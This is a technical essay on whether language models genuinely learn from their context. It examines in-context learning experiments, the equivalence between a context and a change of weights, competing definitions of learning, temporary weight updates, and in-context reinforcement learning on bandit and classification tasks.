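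The averages for reversal and stack leave out runs that failed because the model ran out of tokens. The comparison with conventional methods is somewhat unfair to the language models, since the conventional methods trained on 2,000 examples and the language models were given at most 100 in context.

More examples generally helped, and the best average scores mostly came with 50 or 100, many more than the handful people often assume is enough. In a task about completing a path through a maze, where the prompt contained examples but no instructions, average accuracy rose from 9% with two examples to 77% with 100. Some of that gain came from learning the answer format, since de Wynter counted badly formatted answers as wrong and 9% is far worse than guessing on a yes-or-no question.

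In another experiment, de Wynter replaced the instructions with random words and left the examples intact. With a hundred examples, the models scored 80% on parity, matching their best ordinary result. With fifty, they came within 2 points of their best on pattern matching. So they could do the tasks from the examples alone, without following instructions, but they might still have recognised the task, especially as parity is a standard problem in computer science textbooks.

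GPT-4o's average accuracy was higher when all its examples had the same label than when it received the normal mixture. This is hard to explain as learning from labels, because examples of one kind can't directly show what separates it from the other. The model may have learned what that one kind looks like, or it may have relied on the instructions and what it already knew. De Wynter treats the result as a sign that the model can learn the distribution it sees, but task recognition would explain it at least as easily.

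De Wynter changed the distribution by using test problems that were progressively less like the examples. In the pattern-matching task, for example, the average string length rose from 40 characters to 179. Accuracy tended to fall as the difference increased, most steeply with chain-of-thought prompts, which direct a model to write out intermediate steps. The average slope was −1.4 for these prompts and −0.4 for bare examples. Chain-of-thought prompts had also produced the best results on several tasks.

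Performance on one task was also a poor guide to performance on another. A simple machine that reads its input once and has no separate memory can, in principle, solve both pattern matching and the maze problem, but the models' best averages on the two differed by 31 points. De Wynter concluded that in-context learning is mathematically a form of learning but not a robust one, because the models rely on statistical regularities in the prompt and often miss the rule behind them.

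That conclusion depends mostly on the word "robust". A model can satisfy the usual PAC definition of learning even if it labels familiar kinds of strings correctly but fails on much longer ones. The same is true of many conventional systems that everyone agrees have learned something. The conventional methods in these experiments also got worse when the problems changed, except on parity. Brittleness is therefore a good reason to call in-context learning weak, but denying that it is learning for this reason alone would be inconsistent. Definitions from psychology have other requirements, such as a lasting effect.

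De Wynter points out two limits of these results. The tasks were artificial, so models could make little use of their knowledge of language, which is a large part of their ability in ordinary use. The study also excluded reasoning models, which generate a long chain of thought before they answer and have since become standard. De Wynter expects them to do better but to remain brittle on hard tasks. The accuracy figures therefore don't measure what current systems can do.

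### Context as a change of weights

Some researchers argue that a context has the same effect as a change to the model's weights, which would make in-context learning look much more like training. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) gives an exact formula for this change.

A transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all large language models, consists of a stack of blocks. In each block, an attention layer gathers information from the context into a list of numbers for the current token. A second part of the block then processes the list, beginning by multiplying it by a matrix of weights W. Let a be the list that attention produces without the context, and a′ the list it produces with the context. The block normally computes Wa′. We want a change ΔW that gives the same result when the context is missing:

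(W + ΔW)a = Wa′

Subtracting Wa from both sides leaves

ΔW a = W(a′ − a)

Many matrices satisfy this equation. The smallest of them, measured by the sum of its squared entries, is

ΔW = W(a′ − a)aᵀ / |a|²

where aᵀ is a written as a row and |a|² is the sum of the squares of its entries. To check the formula, multiply it by a. The product aᵀa equals |a|² and cancels the denominator, which leaves W(a′ − a) as required.

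In a simple case, W is the identity matrix, which leaves every list unchanged, and the context changes a = (1, 0) to a′ = (1, 1). Then a′ − a is (0, 1) and |a|² is 1, so the formula gives a ΔW with rows (0, 0) and (1, 0). The new weights W + ΔW have rows (1, 0) and (1, 1). Multiplying them by (1, 0) gives (1, 1), which is what the block would have computed with the context present.

The formula extends to a full stack of blocks, although real transformers also need a second correction, a list of numbers to add. Dherin and colleagues tested the extended version on a ten-block transformer they had trained to fit straight-line relationships. Its outputs with the context and with altered weights agreed to about one part in a million.

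The equivalence is real, but it supports the word "learning" less than it first seems to, because the equivalent change of weights depends on the token that the model is currently processing. Suppose the context turns a second token's list from (0, 1) into (1, 1). If we apply the weights from the earlier calculation to (0, 1), the result is still (0, 1) instead of (1, 1). The formula requires a different change for this token, with rows (0, 1) and (0, 0). Likewise, when a user tells a chatbot to use metric units, the equivalent change of weights differs between the token at which the model produces "344" and the token at which it produces "kilometres".

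The computer also never makes these changes. Dherin and colleagues call the updates implicit because the hardware performs a different calculation with the same result. We can redescribe almost any device with two inputs in a similar way. After someone types "7 +" into a pocket calculator, it acts as a machine that adds seven to the next number. That description is accurate, but few people would say the calculator had learned to add seven.

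The formula also holds for any prompt and almost any weights, including the random weights of an untrained network. De Wynter gave five of the nine tasks to a small Qwen model with random weights. It scored zero on all of them, however many examples it received, and mostly produced strings of unrelated characters. Each context still had an equivalent change of weights in that model, but the model had learned nothing from it. An equivalent change of weights is therefore not enough to make in-context learning a kind of learning, and we would also need to know that the change improves the model's answers.

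### The comparison with gradient descent

Gradient descent, the method used to train nearly all neural networks, repeatedly moves the weights in the direction that reduces an error. Dherin and colleagues show that, as tokens enter the context one by one, the implicit weights move in steps of the same form. They warn, however, that this form is almost guaranteed. Any sequence of changes, even in a bank balance, can be described as gradient descent if we can choose a new measure of error at each step, because we can always choose one that the change reduces.

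The comparison means more if the error is one someone would want to reduce. Earlier researchers had found such a case in simplified transformers, and Dherin and colleagues derive the same case from their formula. The examples are pairs of numbers x and y, and the model has to predict y for a new x. With a simplified attention layer and specially chosen weights, the model's answer equals the prediction of a straight line through zero whose slope has been adjusted by one step of gradient descent on the squared errors.

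Suppose the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), the line's slope starts at 0, and the step size is 0.1. Each example contributes its error times its x, so the total is 2 × 1 + 4 × 2 = 10, and the slope moves by 0.1 × 10, from 0 to 1. For a new x of 3, the model now predicts 3. The correct answer is 6, so one step has moved the prediction halfway there from 0. This calculation fits a line to data, and the network does it with fixed weights.

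It shows that a transformer can do this, but not that language models do. Dherin and colleagues also compared the implicit changes with actual fine-tuning on the same examples, in a transformer with ordinary attention. Both reduced the prediction error in similar ways, and the changes pointed in similar directions. But this transformer had trained only on straight-line problems, so we might expect it to behave like a line-fitting procedure.

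In *Do Pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) objected that the hand-built weights and purpose-trained models in the earlier work differ from language models trained on ordinary text. They also found that in-context learning and gradient descent respond differently to the order of the examples. In the line-fitting case, the single step adds up the contributions of all the examples, so their order makes no difference, whereas Kossen and colleagues found that language models give more weight to examples near the end. Gradient descent that takes one example at a time does depend on order, so this counts against the simple version of the comparison but not every version.

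Dherin and colleagues also looked for a single weight change that could replace a context for all tokens. In general, no exact replacement exists. In the example above, a matrix of four ones gives the right result for both tokens, but it also turns (1, 1) into (2, 2), whether or not the context would have done so. So they computed the changes for a sample of up to 100 inputs and found the single matrix that best fitted them. In a one-block transformer, again trained on straight-line problems, this approximation worked well on new inputs once the sample was large enough.

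If engineers installed such a matrix in a model, they could delete the examples and the model would still behave roughly as though it had them. This would change the model's weights in the ordinary sense. In a normal conversation nobody does this, and the examples stop affecting the model's answers once they leave the context.

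## Which definitions of learning does adjustment during use satisfy?

PAC learning, the formal definition, covers only how often a system is right after it receives examples. People who doubt that a chatbot learns from its users are usually concerned with something else, such as whether the effect lasts or whether the weights change. Lövdén, Hansson and Voits (2026), in *Learning*, cite a list of more than 50 definitions from psychology, neuroscience, behavioural ecology and computer science. Whether a chatbot learns also depends on whether "the chatbot" means the weights alone or the whole product, including the conversation and any stored notes.

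### Changes in behaviour

The psychologist S. J. Lachman wrote in 1997 that most psychology textbooks define learning as a change in behaviour due to experience (discussed in De Houwer, Barnes-Holmes and Moors, *What is learning?*, 2013). This definition is too broad, because it counts jumping at a loud bang as learning. It also seems too narrow. In 1930, Tolman and Honzik let rats explore a maze with no food in it. The rats' behaviour showed no effect at the time, but once there was food in the maze, the earlier exploration helped them learn where it was.

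Many authors define learning as a lasting change inside the animal. Michael Domjan's textbook calls it an enduring change in the mechanisms of behaviour. *Learning in Plants* gives persistence as a general condition, but the behaviour has to persist only where it is appropriate. If a chatbot has switched from miles to kilometres at a user's request, it can go back to miles when the user wants them again and still meet this condition. It fails the condition if it goes back to miles in a new chat when the user still wants kilometres.

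De Houwer and colleagues object that psychologists can't easily find the relevant change inside an animal, so they infer it from behaviour, which is an unreliable guide by their own definition. This objection is much weaker for language models, because anyone with two copies of a model's weights can compare them number by number.

Under their own "functional" definition, learning is any change in an organism's behaviour that results from regularities in its environment. A regularity is anything more than one stimulus or one action at a single moment. A repeated sound is a regularity, and so is an action followed by a consequence, even if this happens only once, but a single bang is not. The rats in the maze also count as learning, because the regularity can come long before the change in behaviour. The change doesn't have to last or be an improvement.

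The 2013 definition covers only living organisms. De Houwer and Sean Hughes later extended it to other systems, including machines. De Houwer explained why in the Association for Psychological Science's *A Broader Definition of Learning Could Help Stimulate Interdisciplinary Research*: different systems probably store information in different ways, so a definition based on storage makes them hard to compare.

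By the extended definition, a chatbot that obeys a correction has probably learned. It gave a distance in miles and the user objected, which is an action followed by a consequence. The user's message also contained an instruction, and De Houwer and colleagues discuss learning from instructions. People who are told that a light will be followed by an electric shock may react to the light with fear, even though they have never experienced the two together. Pairing the words "light" and "shock" can't alone explain this, because "a light will not be followed by a shock" pairs them too. De Houwer and colleagues attribute the effect to the instruction combined with a long history of earlier learning that lets the person understand it. A language model gets the equivalent of that history from its training.

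De Houwer and colleagues don't count priming as conditioning, because it is the effect of a single stimulus on the response to the next one. For example, the word "doctor" makes people quicker to recognise "nurse". A sceptic could say that the correction only primes the model in the same way. Priming may be a fair description when one word influences the next answer, but it fits less well when the effect depends on how several things in the context are related, such as sixteen film reviews and their labels.

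Lövdén and colleagues think that purely functional definitions miss the storing of information, which is what most people mean by learning. They propose a definition for all disciplines, in which a system learns when processing information from its environment changes the system's properties in a way that alters both its potential behaviour and its reactions to that information. For example, someone who has learned that Paris is the capital of France reacts differently on being told it again. Lövdén and colleagues also warn that a definition based on one internal change, such as a change to the connection weights in a neural network, may be too narrow to use across disciplines.

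### Better performance, or different weights

Computer scientists have tended to define learning by results. Simon's *Why Should Machines Learn?* (1983) requires changes that let a system do the same task, or similar ones, "more efficiently and more effectively the next time" (as worded in the National University of Singapore's *Learning*, 2004). This definition doesn't specify what must cause the changes. If a technician replaces a faulty sensor in a thermostat, the thermostat meets the definition, but it hasn't learned anything.

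In Tom Mitchell's 1997 textbook *Machine Learning*, a program learns from experience if its performance at some class of tasks, by some measure, improves with that experience. The repaired thermostat no longer counts as learning under this definition, because its improvement came from the technician rather than from experience.

Both definitions exclude learning something false. Suppose a user wrongly insists that London is 214 kilometres from Paris, and the chatbot repeats this for the rest of the chat. A psychologist could say that it had learned a falsehood, and De Houwer and colleagues state that learning need not be beneficial. Under Mitchell's definition, the answer depends on the measure we choose. The chatbot has learned nothing if we measure accuracy, but it has learned if we measure the user's approval.

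Dietterich's *A Knowledge Level Analysis of Learning Programs* distinguishes systems whose knowledge changes over time from systems that only become more efficient. A chatbot that saves the results of a long calculation for reuse has become more efficient, while one with a note that its user prefers metric units has information it lacked before.

The weights-only view of learning takes no account of performance. In January 2026, Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* described learning, at its core, as what happens "when a model updates its weights". By this standard, a chatbot learns nothing from praise. The article compares a chatbot's stored notes to the tattoos that the hero of the film *Memento* uses as clues because he can't form new memories. The rule is easy to apply and marks a distinction that engineers care about. But the article doesn't keep to it, since it also credits GPT-3 with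 first demonstrating that language models can "learn via text interactions".

Richard Sutton, the textbook's co-author, argued in a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel that learning from experience means acting, observing what happens and changing as a result, whereas language models learn from records of what people did. He also said that they don't change when something unexpected happens to them in use. The first point applies to pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, but it is less convincing for RLVR, where the model learns from trying its own answers. The second is correct for any model with fixed weights, if "change" means a change of weights.

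### Six cases

The table applies the definitions to the whole chatbot product, except in the last column, which covers only the weights. "Lasting change" is the textbook definition with the persistence condition, and the functional column uses the version extended to machines.

| Case | Lasting change | Functional (De Houwer and colleagues) | Simon | Mitchell | Lövdén and colleagues | Weights only (Transformer) |
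|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A correction obeyed in the same chat | Doubtful | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| The same chat once closed, when the user starts a new one | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| A stored note read next week | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Weights changed while reading, then discarded | No | Yes, while reading | Yes, while reading | Yes, while reading | Yes, while reading | Yes |
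| Retraining on logged feedback | Yes | Yes | Yes, if answers improve | Yes, if answers improve | Yes | Yes |
| A thermostat | No | No | No | No | No | No |

The first row is doubtful for the textbook definition because nobody has fixed how long a change must last, and a chat can last two minutes or be revisited for months. The second row is also less clear if the user reopens the old chat, because the software puts the correction back into the context and the kilometres return. That looks a little like the rats' hidden knowledge of the maze, but the chatbot needs the original words again, while the rats did not need to repeat their first exploration.

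Some answers change if we count only the weights as the system. The first and third rows then become "no" under Lövdén and colleagues' definition, because nothing inside the system has changed.

Retraining gets a "yes" in every column, but the model that learns may not be the one people were using. De Houwer and colleagues distinguish the adaptation of an individual during its life from the adaptation of a species over generations. Continuing to train an existing model on its users' feedback fits the first description. Training a new model from scratch on data that includes the old model's conversations seems closer to the second, because the old model is unchanged.

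### The thermostat and its dial

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, use a thermostat to argue that responding to a change is not enough to show learning, because the rule behind the response may stay fixed. Likewise, they argue, a language model's changing outputs don't show that the model has made a lasting change to itself. A thermostat even senses the effect of its own switching, as *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) points out, but never revises anything as a result.

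Engineers have had a separate word for this, "adaptive". *Models of Learning Systems* (1978) quotes a definition of an adaptive system as one that responds acceptably, by some measure, when its environment or its own structure changes. A thermostat can be adaptive in this sense without learning. *A General Theory of Intelligence* suggests plotting a system's ability over time. A system that runs on instinct alone gives a horizontal line, and so would a thermostat.

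The argument refutes the view that a suitable response is enough to count as learning, but it doesn't show that a corrected chatbot is like a thermostat. A thermostat does the same thing every time the room is at 19 degrees, while a chatbot answers the same question differently after a correction. A sceptic can reply that the model is still applying one fixed rule to a longer text. That is true of the model, but the product as a whole now also uses the conversation to produce its answers.

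The thermostat's dial is harder to dismiss. Suppose someone turns it from 20 degrees to 18. When the room is at 19 degrees, the heating used to come on and now stays off, possibly for years. This is a lasting change in behaviour with an external cause, and it suits the owner better, but nobody would say that the thermostat had learned to save energy. The functional definition can exclude this case because turning the dial is a single event. Under the other definitions, excluding it requires another reason, and the obvious one is that the manufacturer built in both the setting and its effect.

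Telling a model to "use metric units" is much like changing a setting. A company could offer the same choice in a menu, and a stored note that the user prefers metric units has much the same effect. The model's adjustment satisfies several definitions of learning, but calling it learning tells us little. The word is more informative when no such setting could have existed in advance, as when Kossen and colleagues' models used labelled private messages to work out which of two researchers had written a new one.

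### Weights that change for the length of a book

Weight changes can be temporary, though people often equate them with lasting changes because the two go together in ordinary training. Dynamic evaluation, an old technique, updates a model's weights in small training steps as the model processes a text. Saka (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?*, applied this to current open models and restored the original weights after each document.

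The model processed a book in chunks of 128 tokens, with about 2,000 preceding tokens as context. The software recorded how well the model predicted each chunk, then took one gradient descent step on that chunk, changing only some of the weights in the last quarter of the network. Because scoring came first, the model was never scored on text it had already trained on.

Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, improved on all 98 books that Saka tested. Its average loss fell by 0.216, or about 7%, so the typical probability of the correct next token rose by about 24%. The improvement was roughly twice as large in the last tenth of a book as in the first. On 20 of the books, Saka also tested an unchanged model with a context of 32,000 tokens, and its loss was almost the same as with 2,000 (3.091 against 3.093). With changing weights and the 2,000-token context, the loss was 2.922. Saka attributes the improvement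 to the weight changes shifting the model's predictions towards the book's vocabulary and style.

By the weights-only view, the model learned, even though the software then restored the original weights and the model was no better prepared for the same book the next day. A stored note can last for years without changing any weights. So anyone who objects that chatbots don't learn because nothing lasts should count the note as learning, but not the temporary weight changes. Anyone who objects that the weights don't change should count only the temporary changes.

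The temporary weight changes also stored very little that the model could look up. Saka tested Qwen3-4B on questions about documents too long for the short context. The model answered 84% correctly with the whole document in context and 32% with only the last part. It answered 31% correctly when it had only the last part in context but had first updated its weights on the whole document.

Another of Saka's experiments is stronger evidence against the weights-only view. The task was to judge whether sets of three whole numbers followed a hidden rule. With the rule in its context, Qwen3-8B scored 0.85 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Saka then removed the rule from the context and trained the model 20 times on the sentence that stated it. The model could then recite the rule perfectly, but it scored 0.50. If only weight changes count as learning, the model learned the rule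 only in the second case, where it could not use it.

A defender could reasonably say that a change of weights is necessary for learning but not sufficient. We then need another test for which changes count, and the natural one is whether the model performs better. Saka also found a way of training that passes this test. When the model was trained on its own judgments, made with the rule in its context, its score without the rule reached 0.83, compared with 0.84 with the rule present.

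### When a context works like weights

Some models blur the line further. In the newer Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.8 models, three of every four blocks replace ordinary attention with a matrix S that changes with every token. The block turns each token into two lists of numbers, a key k and a value v. In Saka's simplified form, the update is

S_new = S − β(Sk − v)kᵀ

where kᵀ is k written as a row. If k has length 1, the matrix's output for that key moves a fraction β of the way towards v. Suppose β is 0.5, the output is 0 and the value is 4. After one update the output is 2, and after a second update with the same key and value it is 3. This is gradient descent on half the squared difference between Sk and v, with β as the step size.

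Saka's technique improved these models' predictions by less than 1%, probably because updating S already has most of the same effect, though the older and newer Qwen models also differ in other ways. The software updates S in every ordinary chat and can discard it afterwards. Whether S counts as "weights" is a matter of convention. It does not if weights are the numbers that are set during training and stay fixed in ordinary use. But anyone who defines learning as gradient descent on a matrix inside the network would have to say that these models learn whenever they read.

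*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) describes a model by how fast its parts change. In an ordinary transformer, it assigns an infinite update frequency to attention, which responds to every new token, and a frequency of zero to the weights that hold long-term knowledge once training is over. It also describes pretraining as a form of in-context learning in which the context is the entire training data. The paper's own model, HOPE, adds memories that update at speeds between these two extremes.

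On this account, learning in a chat and learning in training are the same kind of process at different speeds. Behrouz and colleagues still see a serious gap in current models, because nothing in the context ever reaches the slower weights. They compare the models to people with anterograde amnesia, who keep their old memories but can't form new long-term ones. In-context learning can therefore count as real learning under the same theory that explains why people complain that chatbots don't learn. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that the idea was not new and that HOPE probably just forgets a little less.

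### The comparison with working memory

If a chatbot's context is a short-term memory, the broader definitions of learning may include too much. When you remember a phone number just long enough to dial it, experience has changed your behaviour and improved your dialling, but we wouldn't normally say that you had learned the number. By the same reasoning, a chatbot that uses a correction only until the chat ends hasn't learned it.

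This is a good reason not to count every use of the context as learning, but it doesn't show that learning has to last. Someone who picks up a card game on holiday and forgets the rules by the next summer still learned to play it. The difference may be that the rules of a game apply to hands the player has never seen, whereas the phone number can't be applied to anything new. If so, a chatbot that repeats a distance from earlier in the chat has not learned it, but one that infers an unfamiliar rule from examples and applies it to new cases has learned the rule.

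The comparison is also imperfect because people can keep only a few items in mind and lose them quickly when distracted, while a model's context can hold several books. The text in the context doesn't fade, though the model may use some parts of it poorly.

### Disagreements about words and about facts

No experiment could settle the disagreement over the correction about miles, because both sides would predict kilometres for the rest of the chat, miles in a new one, and identical weights throughout. The same is true of stored notes. If engineers copied the weights to another computer without the note, the copy would lack the preference, and if they gave the note to a different model, that model would probably follow the preference. Whether "the chatbot" has learned then depends on whether the note is part of the chatbot. We readily say that a company has learned from an accident when it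 rewrites its safety manual, even if every employee who was there has left. A reply in the discussion around *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* makes a similar point, that a system can learn continually without its language model doing so.

Researchers disagree on the factual question of whether text in the context can do everything that a change of weights can. Lambert, quoted in Transformer, expects that scaling up present systems will produce something indistinguishable from the way people keep learning. Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed disagree. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they argue that the world is vastly more complex than any agent, so an agent must continuously update its approximations of it. They have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience.

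In Saka's measurements, keeping facts in the context worked much better than training on them, but training worked better for a difficult skill. After training on 30 facts one by one, Qwen3-4B recalled only 23% of them when the questions were rephrased, and its score on school mathematics fell from 86.5% to 48.5%, partly because it stopped giving answers in the required format. The difficult skill was identifying which legal holding a court had cited. Qwen3-8B scored 69% with no examples, 66.5% with a few in its context, and 77.5% after training a small set of extra weights on 1,024 labelled examples. This comparison favours training because the context held far fewer examples. A fairer test would put all 1,024 in the context and leave the model's weights unchanged.

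## Can a model with fixed weights do reinforcement learning within a conversation?

A textbook reinforcement learner keeps an estimate of what each action pays, usually written Q, and corrects it after every reward r. One common rule moves the estimate halfway towards the latest reward:

Q ← Q + 0.5 (r − Q)

If lever A's estimate starts at 0 and the lever pays 1, then 0, then 1, the estimate goes to 0.5, then 0.25, then 0.625. If lever B has paid 1 on its only pull, its estimate is 0.5, so the learner prefers A. If A had paid 1, 1, 0 instead, its estimate would have ended at 0.375 and the learner would prefer B. After each update, the learner can discard the reward because it only needs the estimates.

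A language model with fixed weights has no stored estimate to correct. It computes the probabilities of the next pull from the whole list of past pulls and payouts in its context. It may in effect compare the levers' average payouts, or it may just continue a pattern in the text, such as naming the lever that appears most often. Only the first would be in-context reinforcement learning, in which rewards in the context drive the improvement.

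Experiments can help tell the two apart. If the rewards drive the choices, changing only the payouts in the list should change the next pull. The model should earn more as the list grows, and more than it would from the same number of attempts without rewards. It should also try unfamiliar levers often enough to find the best one, even when their names give no clue.

### Networks trained to learn from rewards in their input

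Researchers first produced this behaviour by training networks specifically for it. In *RL²* (2016), Duan, Schulman and colleagues trained a network on many small problems, including bandits and mazes. The network's input included its previous action and the resulting reward, and it kept its internal memory between attempts at the same problem. Ordinary reinforcement learning changed the weights slowly, across problems. On a new problem, the weights stayed fixed and only the memory changed, but the network still improved from one attempt to the next.

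Laskin, Wang and colleagues introduced Algorithm Distillation, which relies on imitation, in 2022. They recorded the full histories of reinforcement learning programs, from clumsy early attempts to competent late ones, and trained a transformer to predict the next action. Since the recorded programs got better over time, predicting them well means choosing actions that get better too. In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) credit this work with the term "in-context reinforcement learning". They also note that the transformer got better at bandit problems whose best levers were the opposite of those in its training, so it can't simply have memorised which levers were best.

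A network with fixed weights can therefore carry out reinforcement learning. But these networks were trained on long records of actions and rewards from many related problems. Most of a chatbot's training is different, so we need separate evidence about what a chatbot does when its prompt contains rewards.

### Rewards in an ordinary model's context

Monea, Bosselut and colleagues (2024) turned classification tasks into contextual bandits in *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners*. In one task, Banking77, each question from a bank customer belongs to one of 77 categories, such as "declined transfer". The model has to name the category without seeing a list of them. The software then adds a message to the prompt. If the answer is correct, the message says so and adds "Good job!" If it is wrong, the message says so and tells the model it can do better, but doesn't give the right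 category. As the model worked through 10,000 questions, the researchers repeatedly measured its accuracy on 500 others.

The obvious method, putting all past attempts into the context, lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights) on Banking77 from 17% to 10%. Keeping only the correct answers and putting a random tenth of them into the context for each new question worked much better. Llama reached 66%, and Qwen2.5 (7 billion weights) rose from 6% to 72%. The changing context made the models' answers more varied, which helped them find categories they had not yet tried. When the researchers instead filled the context with correctly labelled examples, the two models reached 85% and 86%.

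Monea and colleagues then varied the feedback while still drawing a random tenth of the past attempts. The table gives Llama's final accuracy, in per cent, on Banking77 and CLINC150, a similar task with 150 categories.

| Past attempts in the context | Banking77 | CLINC150 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.2 | 24.6 |
| Correct ones only | 66.0 | 81.4 |
| All, with accurate feedback | 45.8 | 58.2 |
| All, with a tenth of the feedback reversed | 39.4 | 58.6 |
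| All, without feedback | 30.8 | 38.8 |
| All, with all the feedback reversed | 28.2 | 44.8 |
| Wrong ones only | 21.4 | 20.8 |

The researchers call the gains without rewards negligible, which is too strong for this method. Accuracy rose by about 14 points on both tasks when the context contained no feedback. On CLINC150 it rose by 20 points when the software praised every wrong answer and criticised every right one. The attempts presumably help because they show what the questions are like and which categories exist, much as examples with random labels did for Min and colleagues. Accurate feedback added another 15 points on Banking77 and 19 on CLINC150, and we can credit this part to the rewards.

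The largest gain came from the software deleting the wrong answers. In these runs, the model's task was to follow correct examples, which is ordinary in-context learning except that the model had produced the examples itself. The arrangement resembles Michie's matchboxes, where the boxes supplied the moves and the operator decided which beads to add. The model and the software together can fairly be described as doing reinforcement learning. Whether the model did so alone is less clear, because every answer in its context came with the same praise.

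Tests with meaningless category names, such as "label" and a number, provide stronger evidence that the rewards mattered, because the model can't guess the category from its name. On CLINC150, Llama's accuracy rose from 1% to 28% using only its own successes. On an easier task with six categories, it rose from 3% to 84%. Monea and colleagues found no improvement with meaningless names when the model received no rewards.

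An ordinary chat is closer to the method that failed, because mistakes normally stay in the transcript. If a chatbot gives three wrong answers and the user only writes "wrong" after each, the context contains three wrong answers and no right one. With 77 categories, each "wrong" rules out only one. Monea and colleagues suggest that models may need to reason explicitly about their mistakes to learn from them. Their models answered without such reasoning. Current chatbots often reason before answering, so they may use this kind of feedback better.

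### Better attempts or just more of them

As in the pass@k tests, extra attempts alone let a model solve more problems, so Song and colleagues compared attempts made with rewards against plain repeated sampling. One of their tasks was the Game of 24, in which the player makes 24 from four numbers using basic arithmetic. After each attempt, the software added the attempt and its rewards to the context. It then added an instruction, which alternated between trying something completely different and aiming for a higher reward.

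The rewards came from the same model, GPT-4.1. Under a different prompt, it scored whether 24 was still reachable after each step. Given 4, 9, 10 and 13, one attempt began with 10 − 4 = 6 and received a 3, the score for "sure". The next step, 13 − 6 = 7, received a 0. A reader who sees these scores can keep the 6 and find the solution, 6 × (13 − 9) = 24. The rewards are scores, but because each step gets one, they also show roughly where an attempt went wrong.

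The method solved 90% of 100 puzzles within 50 attempts each, compared with 49% for plain sampling. To test whether plain sampling did worse only because its attempts were too similar, the researchers also told the model to give a different answer each time, without rewards. This did significantly worse than the full method. Setting all the rewards to zero also lowered performance.

They did not shuffle the rewards among the attempts, which would be a sharper control because shuffled rewards look normal but no longer indicate which attempts were good. In a separate analysis of Qwen3-32B, they assigned random rewards of 1 or 10 to past answers and measured the attention heads, the components that determine how strongly earlier text affects the current token. In 29% of the heads, attention to an answer varied with its reward, against about 5% expected by chance. The rewards therefore affect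 the computation, but this analysis didn't test whether they improve the answers.

Another experiment makes it less likely that the gains came from knowledge the model already had. Song and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 mini the titles of 30 scientific papers published after its training data ended, and asked it to write their abstracts. The reward was the share of the real abstract's wording that appeared in the model's version. Over 200 attempts this share rose to 0.59, while the best of 1,024 plain samples reached 0.44. Since the model had never processed the real abstracts, the rewards were its only source of information about their wording. However, the measure doesn't penalise extra words, so a model could raise its score by writing longer abstracts. That would still be an improvement driven by reward, but less impressive than working out the real wording.

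The method also helped in ScienceWorld, a text game in which the model carries out simple experiments such as boiling water. Counting the best attempt at each task, the model averaged 88 points out of 100 with the method and 75 with plain sampling. Results elsewhere were less consistent, although the paper claims that the method outperformed the alternatives "in all settings". On problems from the AIME mathematics competition, Qwen3-32B with its reasoning mode on solved 80% with rewards and 83% with Self-Refine, in which a model criticises its own answers in words.

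### Exploration

Making good use of past rewards isn't enough if the model never tries the best option. In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 a game with five buttons. The best button paid out 60% of the time and the others 40%.

In five of ten 100-round games, GPT-4 with the simplest prompt never pressed the best button after round 50. The same failure occurred in 2% of runs with UCB, a standard algorithm that adds a bonus to the estimates of rarely tried options, and in 48% of runs with a greedy program, which always picks the button with the highest average so far. If the best button gives a reward of 0 on its first try and another button gives 1, the best button's average stays at 0 and the other's stays above 0, so the greedy program never returns to the best one.

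Only one of the many combinations of model and prompt succeeded. In that combination, the prompt hinted to GPT-4 that it should explore, asked it to reason in writing, and replaced the list of past rounds with the number of presses and the average reward for each button. These averages are close to what a textbook learner would store, so the software was doing part of the learner's work. In longer games, the model never pressed the best button during the second half in 12% of runs with the raw list, compared with 3% with the averages. Krishnamurthy and colleagues note that supplying averages may not work for complex problems. If there are many different situations, the model may encounter each one only a few times, so each average would summarise very little data.

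Those models date from 2023, and later results are mixed. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) found that more explicit prompts made GPT-4 explore much more efficiently. In *TextBandit* (2025), which gave models similar choices with feedback in words, Qwen3-4B picked the best option 89% of the time, while the larger Qwen3-8B did so only 37% of the time. Training on such problems can also help. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) reports that trained models could handle games six times longer than their training games, and that the skill transferred more reliably after reinforcement learning than after imitation.

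*Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) tested three newer models on games with three options. It measured regret, the reward a player loses by not always choosing the best option, on a scale from 0 for perfect play to 1 for always choosing the worst. In the simplest version, each option paid a fixed amount, and the prompt summarised past rewards as averages. When the options had meaningless names such as "f4tjo5", Qwen3-32B and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite had a regret of about 0.15, the same as UCB. OLMo-3.1 did worse, with a regret of 0.29 to 0.47.

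However, the names could override the rewards. When the worst option was named "Highest" and the best "Lowest", Qwen's regret rose to between 0.71 and 0.90. OLMo's regret reached 1.00 in one scenario, meaning it chose the worst option every time, even though trying each option once would have revealed the best. Gemini's regret was at most 0.27 with these names, but it reached 0.56 in a clothing game where the misleading names drew on general knowledge.

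The sign of the rewards also mattered. The models explored much more when the options gave rewards of −25, −50 and −75 than when they gave 75, 50 and 25. The second set is the first with 100 added to every reward, and UCB would make the same choices with both. In GRPO, similarly, subtracting the same amount from every reward leaves training unchanged. A reward in training only scales the change in weights, but a reward in a prompt is text, and the model's response to a minus sign depends on what it has learned about losses and bad results. This isn't necessarily a defect, since trying something else after a loss is often sensible, but it means the model isn't running a standard bandit algorithm.

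All three are fairly small models by 2026 standards, and stronger systems may explore better.

### Feedback in words

The phrase "verbal reinforcement learning" comes from the subtitle of *Reflexion* (2023), by Shinn, Cassano and colleagues. In their method, the model's weights stay fixed. The model attempts a task, receives a signal such as a failed software test, and writes a short reflection on what went wrong. The software then adds the reflection to the context for the next attempt.

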